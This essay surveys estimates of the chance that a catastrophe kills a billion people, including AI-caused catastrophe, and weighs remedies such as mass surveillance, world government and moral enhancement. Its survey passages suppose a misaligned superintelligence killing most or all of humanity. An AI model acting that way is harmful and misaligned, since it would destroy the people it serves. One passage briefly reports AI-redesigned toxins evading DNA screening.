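| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |

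Together, the answers suggest that a nuclear war that killed a billion people would leave survivors nine times out of ten, while a superintelligence that killed a billion would go on to kill everyone. These proportions are rough because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

Sandberg and Bostrom asked for an overall probability only for extinction, and the median answer was 19 percent. The answer on war alone implies that the overall chance of a billion deaths is at least 30 percent. Combining war with nanotechnology weapons, engineered pandemics, terrorism and AI as if the five causes were independent gives 47 percent. But an army might use an engineered disease or a nanotechnology weapon in a war, so this figure may count some deaths twice. Even 30 percent is at least three times what Clauset's power law gives for a century.

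Sandberg and Bostrom said readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They did not report how many people answered. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to take them more seriously than most people do.

The answers also reflect what such people were discussing at the time. Respondents thought nanotechnology weapons, which still do not exist, were as likely as nuclear war to kill a billion people and five times as likely to kill everyone.

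### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute used a more careful method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Eighty were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events over months or a few years.

The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population of 5,000 or fewer. Ten percent of humanity is about 830 million people today, slightly less than a gigadeath, but it would be just over a billion if the world's population passes 10 billion later this century, as the United Nations expects. The five-year limit excludes some gigadeath events, such as a series of wars and famines that kills a billion people over 20 years.

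The institute's post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and of extinction at 6 percent. The median superforecaster said 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Experts gave a 12 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe, and superforecasters about 2 percent. For nuclear war, experts said 8 percent and superforecasters 4 percent.

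Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs", although the organisers had hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would combine into an agreed estimate.

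In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another study, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. After weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population. The two groups were much closer on this question, with the worried group at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm.

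### Later rounds

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a panel of 339 AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026 it asked them about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert estimated that, by 2100, there is a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause and a 5 percent chance of one caused by AI.

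Those figures are about half what the tournament's experts gave four years earlier, but the institute chose the two groups differently, so the drop does not necessarily mean the danger has halved. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives unusual attention to human extinction.

The 2026 panel also considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a fast one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the fast one.

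The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 the median forecast of four leading models was a 19 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 12.3 percent chance of one caused by AI. Both figures are about twice the human experts'. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

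There is some reason to trust AI models as forecasters, since one matched the superforecasters on the institute's own test in July. But as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to unusual kinds of question. The four models' forecasts are also not independent of one another, because OpenAI made two of the models, Anthropic made the other two, and all four have probably learned from the human debate about these risks.

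In other surveys, "catastrophic" includes much smaller disasters. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) explains that a million deaths would count as catastrophic, but $100 billion in financial losses without any deaths would also count.

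### Ord's estimates, and why extinction is a different question

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known individual estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put the risk at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. Ord worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, so his estimates are not fully independent of theirs.

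In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he found that some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded his earlier estimates, most of them to the nearest factor of ten, and no risk had changed by that much.

The table sets these estimates side by side. All except Ord's run to 2100.

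| Who | What counts | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | AI | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | A billion deaths | 10% | 10% | 5% | not asked |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dead within five years | 8% | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.8% | 2% | 9% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | – | – | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, 2026 | The same | – | – | 12% | 19% |
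| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 17% |

Ord's figure for nuclear war is a hundredth of the Oxford survey's, but the two do not conflict. He rated the risk low partly because scientists know of no way that a war with current arsenals would kill everyone. Such a war could still kill a billion people. In the largest war that Xia's team modelled, more than five billion people died and about a billion survived. The superforecasters also gave a nuclear catastrophe a much higher chance (about 4 percent) than extinction through nuclear war (about 0.07 percent).

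No fixed multiplier converts the probability of extinction into the probability of gigadeath. Based on the Oxford answers, the multiplier would be ten for nuclear war and one for AI. Ord's numbers cannot serve as a minimum for gigadeath, because his 1 in 10 for AI also covers outcomes without mass killing, such as a permanent tyranny.

Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* adds that people may anchor on them, starting from his figures and adjusting too little when they form their own. Later estimates close to Ord's may therefore be partly based on his.

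### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2002 Martin Rees staked $1,000 on the prediction that by 2020 an instance of bioerror or bioterror would have killed a million people, according to the passage from *Our Final Hour* quoted in Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*. In 2017 Steven Pinker bet $400 against a revised version, in which Rees predicted that a single attack or accident with germs would cause a million casualties within six months, beginning by the end of 2020 at the latest. The new wording was easier to satisfy, because casualties include people who need hospital treatment as well as the dead.

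Pinker thought few people wanted senseless destruction. He also pointed out that successful bioterrorism had killed only a handful of people, and that an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant had killed 66.

Countries reported about 1.3 million deaths from covid-19 in the second half of 2020 alone, so the pandemic was large enough to meet the terms of the bet. The result depends on where the virus came from. Rees was right if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker was right if it passed to people from wild or farmed animals.

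According to UnHerd, the bet was still unsettled in 2021, after its deadline. Matt Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, expected Rees to end up paying but thought this would be the wrong result. He added in The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* that Rees feared that identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China. Rees had "fervently hoped to lose", according to a New Statesman article quoted in Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID*.

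The question remains open. Ord said in 2024 that credible investigations were about evenly split. In 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group thought the available evidence favoured an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory one, partly because China had not shared the data the group had requested. The CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence. The bet is not known to have been settled.

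Rees and Pinker chose a precise event, a deadline and a judge for their bet, and still could not get a clear answer. Even a clear answer would be little help in judging how likely a gigadeath is, because the threshold was a million casualties, a thousandth of a billion, and many of those people would recover. If Rees did win, it was because of an accident, which would be poor evidence about terrorists.

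### Why the numbers are weak

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (October 2026) describes a comparison of crowd forecasts with outcomes on about a million questions. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

Nobody can check forecasts of a gigadeath against past outcomes, because one has never happened. If 100 unrelated disasters each have a 1 percent chance of happening, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will. It would take about 300 such forecasts without a single disaster to cast serious doubt on the 1 percent figure, but a forecast about this century can be tested only once.

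People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes asking members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. The median was 5 percent when they simply gave a percentage, but below one in a million when they first saw examples of very unlikely events. Many people evidently use "5 percent" to mean "unlikely", and most surveys ask for percentages.

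Detailed stories can seem more likely than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A scenario such as *AI 2027* can mislead readers in the same way, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told.

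Splitting a danger into many causes has a similar effect, which Sandberg and Bostrom called unpacking bias. People who estimate six causes separately tend to reach a higher total than people who estimate the danger as a whole. But a list can leave out causes. A member of Samotsvety (2024), a team of successful forecasters, worried that Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of updating probabilities, breaks down when the right categories are missing. Team members still disagreed after listing the categories, and four of them put the chance of a third world war at 10, 10, 12 and 40 percent.

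The choice of respondents can bias the estimates in either direction. People who study extinction probably chose the subject because it already worried them, which may make their estimates too high. Superforecasters earned their title on questions about the near future, where the safest guess is usually that little will change. If they assume the same over a century, their estimates may be too low.

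### Multiplying guesses

A forecaster can break a question into steps instead of guessing the whole answer at once, for example when estimating the chance that a terrorist group kills a billion people with an engineered disease by 2100. The ranges below are invented, but many informed people would find both ends of each defensible.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: a group can obtain such a disease | 5% | 16% | 50% |
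| Motive: a group with access tries to use it | 5% | 16% | 50% |
| Success: the attempt kills a billion people | 1% | 4.5% | 20% |
| All three | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 20 |

The highest answer is 2,000 times the lowest, although no single range spans more than a factor of 20. The middle answer is also too low for weighing the danger, because a few high combinations raise the average chance. That average is about 1 in 400 if the three steps are independent and every value in a range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale.

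The steps are probably not independent. If a disease became easy to make, more groups could try to use it, and try more often. If all three chances rose and fell together, the average would be about 1 in 150. The formula for many individuals, each with a small chance of causing disaster, has the same weakness.

A forecaster can also change the answer by splitting the estimate into steps. Someone who would give the attack a 20 percent chance of success might instead list five obstacles and give the group a 60 percent chance of passing each. Multiplying those chances gives the attack only an 8 percent chance of success, even though 60 percent sounds generous for each obstacle.

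### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

Forecasts about AI itself are easier to check, and superforecasters have done badly on them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem.

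The 2022 tournament had already shown the same pattern. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the organisers' scores for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from experts. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

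Superforecasters' risk figures for AI are probably too low as well, since some of their confidence rested on slow progress. The 2026 panel's answers give a rough idea of how much faster progress could raise the risk. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the experts' overall figure of 5 percent would imply about a 38 percent chance of rapid progress. Someone who now thinks rapid progress is 80 percent likely, but accepts the experts' other judgements, would raise the figure to about 8 percent, and someone certain of rapid progress would raise it only to 10 percent.

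Forecasters can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how much harm it will do. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters underestimated what AI systems could do but correctly expected little effect so far on economic growth and employment. Highly capable AI would cause a billion deaths only through further steps, and the Olympiad result provides little evidence about those.

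Superforecasters also did no worse than experts overall. Both groups expected cleaner hydrogen to become cheap sooner than it did, so they did not always underestimate technological progress. The more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about catastrophe. Participants' short-term scores therefore give no reason to prefer the experts' 20 percent chance of catastrophe to the superforecasters' 9 percent, except where the difference comes from AI. Their error about AI is even weaker evidence about nuclear war, where superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe and experts gave 8 percent.

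The next questions can be scored in 2030. The institute asked, for example, whether Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

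## Would the proposed remedies be worse than the danger?

The proposed remedies depend on who is expected to do the killing. People who fear lone individuals propose surveillance, those who fear states propose a world government that could restrain them, and those who blame human nature would change it with drugs or genetic engineering. Each remedy would give somebody great power over everyone else, and a tyrant with that power could also kill on a vast scale.

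### Watching everyone

Bostrom (2019) argued that to survive whatever people may invent, civilisation needs two abilities it now lacks. The first is preventive policing, a state's ability to almost always stop individuals and small groups from doing something highly illegal, even when no punishment would deter them. The second is strong global governance, the world's ability to reliably settle the gravest conflicts between states, even when each has a strong incentive to cheat.

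Neither surveillance nor a world authority would be enough alone. Watching citizens doesn't stop their government from launching missiles, and a world authority that bans a weapon still needs every country to police its own people. If one person could release a disease that killed billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom compared such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates.

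Bostrom illustrated intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and alert an officer if something looks suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names unless investigators need them. He chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments might use it.

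He calculated that monitoring all of humanity would take less than 1 percent of world output if the system cost about $140 per person a year. He did not estimate when the price would fall that far. At that price, monitoring today's population would cost about $1.2 trillion a year, less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. Staffing also looks manageable. If the software wrongly flagged each person once every thousand days, and each alert took ten minutes to check, about 173,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could check them all.

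Reliability is a harder problem. The software would have to detect preparations for a kind of attack nobody had made before, and training it would mean telling more people how the weapon worked. Even if it stopped 99.9 percent of 8,300 would-be attackers, about eight would get through. Civilisation could survive that if each attacker destroyed a city, but perhaps not if even one released a disease that killed billions.

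Bostrom did not conclude that governments should build the panopticon. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He presented the danger as one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against other considerations that he barely discussed. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. Even a system that governments built but kept switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler could turn on.

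He suggested designing the system so that several independent bodies had to approve its use. He also argued that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but a panicking government could also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards.

### The case for tyranny

The philosopher Michael Huemer, a libertarian, described an argument against liberty that he found hard to answer in *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer, 2020). It runs as follows:

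1. The future could contain a vast number of people. If 8 billion people are alive at any time for the next million years, and each lives for 80 years, there will be 100 trillion of them. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore costs 100 million lives on average.
2. Free societies have more crime than police states. The price has been worth paying because criminals without a government behind them have killed a few thousand people at most.
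3. Technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can turn nearly all of it to harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything.
4. People differ so much that at least one in 8 billion would do it.
5. Governments cannot restrict every dangerous technology, because they cannot foresee them all. They cannot rely on defences either, because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them.
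6. That seems to leave constant monitoring of everyone, especially government officials.

Huemer then left a space for his readers to fill in a better alternative. He was defending "a pretty intrusive state" rather than prison camps or censorship, and he admitted choosing the title to attract clicks.

The third step is the weakest because it extends a trend to its limit without showing that any particular weapon is possible. To support the fifth step, Huemer recalled that the United States once told the Soviet Union it would answer any missile defence by building more missiles, which cost less. This is good evidence about missiles but weaker evidence about germs, since an attacker can't overwhelm an air filter just by making more of the same germ.

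*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* disputes the fourth step on the grounds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That would be reassuring if an attack needed thousands of people, but not if it needed only one.

A reader replied that the state has been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said this did not explain how to stop dangerous individuals. The reply is stronger than he allowed, because the fourth step of his own argument also applies to officials. If people vary so much that someone will always misuse a powerful weapon, some official who runs the monitoring will try to misuse that too. The wish to rule other people is also far more common than the wish to kill them all.

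### A world without rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan considered what such officials might do in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked why the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century had ended or softened so soon. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime after less than thirteen years. In the Soviet Union and China, the terror eased after Stalin and Mao died and less fanatical successors took over.

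Caplan thought that rival countries explained much of this. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian regime can last only if each generation of leaders still believes in it, so it must shield future leaders from outside influences. But a regime that cuts itself off, he argued, falls dangerously behind its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that news of better conditions abroad gave new leaders both a reason to relax their rule and a model to follow.

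A world state would have no rivals, so no foreign army could overthrow it and its people could not compare their lives with those of richer neighbours. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that they would also have nowhere to flee. In the interview *Bryan Caplan on open borders, UBI, totalitarianism, AI*, Caplan said a tyrannical world state might last for thousands of years.

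A world government could also cause a gigadeath. If it killed as large a share of its subjects as the Khmer Rouge did, about 1.5 billion people would die, and there would be no other country to invade and stop it, as Vietnam stopped the Khmer Rouge.

Caplan also warned that fear of catastrophe could help create this government. Fascists and communists both argued that the world faced a grave danger that only great sacrifices could overcome. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), he imagined "overblown doomsday worries" becoming the justification for world government. He added that few problems had turned out to be as intolerable as people thought at the time.

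Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He lowered the figure to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remains. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5 percent would imply about a 20 percent chance that the world unites under one government.

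80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than Caplan's estimate, because most long-lasting tyrannies would eventually end. But his estimate covers any tyranny that lasts a thousand years, so they disagree partly about which tyrannies to count.

His historical evidence consists of only a few regimes, and North Korea fits his theory badly. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, although South Korea is next door and far richer. Outside rivals therefore do not always bring a tyranny down, but they do limit how many people it can rule, in North Korea's case to about 26 million.

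Caplan doubted that countries would unite peacefully. He thought unification would probably take a third world war, and perhaps a fourth and fifth, so the remedy might begin with the disaster its supporters want to prevent.

Whether a world state would be worth the risk depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose it had a 25 percent chance of becoming a thousand-year tyranny, and that such a tyranny would be half as bad as the devastation of civilisation. To be worth the risk, the world state would have to reduce the chance of devastation by at least 12.5 percentage points. It could not do so if the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is only 9 percent, as the superforecasters estimate, and the danger passes after that. But someone who expects dangerous inventions to keep appearing for centuries might accept the risk of tyranny.

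### Powers that a dictator could take over

To protect people from a few attackers, an authority must be able to watch everyone, overrule any government and act quickly. A dictator would want the same powers. Bostrom suggested, for example, that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a state secretly rebuilt its own. Anyone who seized control of that authority, as the Terrans seize a world government in de Garis's 2008 story, would have the world's only nuclear arsenal.

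Safeguards against tyranny also weaken the protection. Suppose five independent bodies must all approve an emergency action, and each has a 95 percent chance of approving a justified one in time. The authority would then be able to act in only 77 percent of real emergencies. If it needed only one approval, it would act more often, but a dictator would need to control only one body.

Surveillance might also create new enemies. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warned of a vicious circle in which growing surveillance becomes oppressive, oppression radicalises more people, and governments respond with more surveillance. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father.

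A novel is weak evidence that oppression makes people want to destroy civilisation, and the best-known people who have wanted to kill most of humanity, such as the founders of RISE and the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, lived in democracies. But the effect would not have to be large to matter. If oppression increased the number of would-be attackers tenfold, a system that missed one in a thousand would miss about 83 instead of eight.

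### Changing human nature

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed making people less willing to use such weapons. They argued that humans evolved in small groups and care much more about their relatives and the near future than about distant strangers. They also argued that science has made it possible for a few people to harm millions, and that harming people is easier than helping them.

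Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, claimed that moral education alone will probably not prevent disaster. They wanted researchers to look for means of moral bioenhancement, which are drugs, genetic changes or other biological ways to make people more altruistic and fair. They had acknowledged in 2008 that nobody could yet do this on the scale required.

The main practical difficulty is that the treatment might miss some of the few people who want to destroy civilisation. If there were 8,300 of them, and doctors treated everyone alive with a method that worked 99 percent of the time, 83 would still want to. Those most determined to kill would be the most likely to avoid treatment. Huemer made a similar point when a reader suggested moral training. He replied that culture already teaches people not to murder, which makes murder rare but not rare enough.

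A small group would be easier to change. Bostrom thought rival nuclear powers would be much safer if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But a leader who agreed to treatment might fear that the rival leader had not, and nobody could force either of them to accept it.

A second objection concerns freedom. The philosopher John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, criticised Persson and Savulescu for seeming to want the treatment to be compulsory. He argued that choosing to do right means little if a person cannot choose to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu replied that people who are naturally kind are no less free than others. That is a good answer if the treatment only strengthens sympathy and people choose to take it, but much weaker if the state forces them to.

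A tyrant could also use the same techniques to make people obedient. In a 2008 chapter quoted in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan warned that a totalitarian regime might use genetic testing to protect itself from dissent.

Some treatments might increase the danger. The review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that more empathy may make people kinder to their own group but harsher towards outsiders. In a conflict like the one de Garis predicted, that could make each camp more willing to fight. In *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, Torres argued that enhancement could increase the danger from some kinds of attacker while reducing it from others. For example, someone who wanted to end all suffering by ending all life might become more determined if they felt that suffering more strongly.

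Better morals would also do nothing to prevent accidents. Torres suggested adding treatments that raise intelligence, because studies link higher intelligence to fewer accidents. Harris preferred making people cleverer, which he considered the best defence against disaster. But Persson and Savulescu feared that cleverer people would also invent dangerous technologies faster.

### Killing millions to save billions

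De Garis's Terrans think it right to kill millions of Cosmists if that saves billions of people. By this reasoning, a smaller danger seems to justify killing when they count more future lives. If they count only people alive today, they could justify a war that killed a billion people only if it cut the chance of extinction by about 12 percentage points. If they also count Huemer's 100 trillion future people, a cut of 0.001 percentage points would be enough.

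The Cosmists can use the same arithmetic. If they believe that artilects' lives will be immensely valuable, they can conclude that even a slightly better chance of creating them justifies killing a billion Terrans, and both armies could then go to war convinced that they were doing good.

In essays published in 2021, Torres criticized longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. The essays objected to a 2013 calculation by Bostrom that if humanity's future may contain at least 10^16 lives, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. Torres argued that people who reason this way could excuse almost any atrocity.

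The essays also drew on a story by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. The CIA tells the American president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Nobody knows who or where the person is, so the president considers killing everyone in Germany. By Huemer's figure for the number of future lives, the attack would save 100 million lives on average and kill about 84 million people. Häggström told the story as a warning against applying such calculations mechanically.

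One objection to this reasoning is that nobody knows the risks precisely enough. The attack on Germany might itself start a war that ended in extinction. If the chance of that were even one in a million, the attack would do no good, and no intelligence service can measure risks that small. But this objection doesn't apply to every such killing, because some dangers might be large and well understood.

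Another answer is that people have rights that a good outcome does not override. Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person for their organs, even if those organs would save five others. Many longtermists also accept rules against killing. Ord, for example, warned that people trying to prevent extinction must not feel entitled to do whatever it takes. An absolute rule is hard to defend because it would forbid killing one innocent person to save everyone else. A rule that allowed exceptions only to prevent an enormous and near-certain disaster would avoid this problem and still forbid the attack on Germany.

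History gives a further reason for suspicion, because it shows that a brilliant person can be sure of a disaster that never comes. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, favoured attacking the Soviet Union because he thought war was inevitable. The attack would have killed millions, and the war he expected has still not happened. Luck may be part of the reason, since Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war.

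Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people easily persuade themselves that seizing power or killing opponents would benefit everyone, so anyone who reaches that conclusion should suspect their reasoning. The Terrans have particular reason to suspect theirs, because they would be killing people because of a forecast about machines that did not yet exist.

### Narrower measures

Governments can reduce the danger without watching everyone or altering anyone's mind. Bostrom recommended starting with partial measures in the fields where a dangerous invention seems most likely, such as biotechnology.

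**Control of materials** has worked best against nuclear terrorism. The main obstacle to building a bomb is obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and inspectors count. Nielsen calculated that electricity containing the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000, so energy is not the obstacle. Bostrom advised scientists not to develop laser methods of enriching uranium, because they could make the material easier to produce in secret.

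Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After updates, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Screening does little good if customers can order from a company that doesn't screen, so governments would have to agree on common rules. Laboratories can also check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous germs and protect anyone who reports a colleague.

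**Better defences.** Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" is to speed up protective inventions and slow down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Filters, disease monitoring and stocks of masks also help against natural epidemics. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little of this protection, because someone who prevents an epidemic cannot charge everyone who benefits. Governments could pay for it, or tax companies whose products endanger other people.

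Ćirković proposed mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. Such a map would help governments choose what to slow down, but it could also guide attackers, so its most useful parts would have to stay secret.

**Arms agreements.** States have cut their nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,200 today without a world government, partly through treaties between Washington and Moscow that each side checked with satellites and inspectors. Agreements can also fail. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

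An agreement could prevent nuclear weapons from killing a billion people without abolishing them. By Xia's estimates, 250 small warheads used on crowded cities would kill nearly a billion. The nuclear states would therefore have to cut their combined arsenals to perhaps 200 small warheads, about 2 percent of the present number. If the weapons laboratories are right about soot, they could safely keep more.
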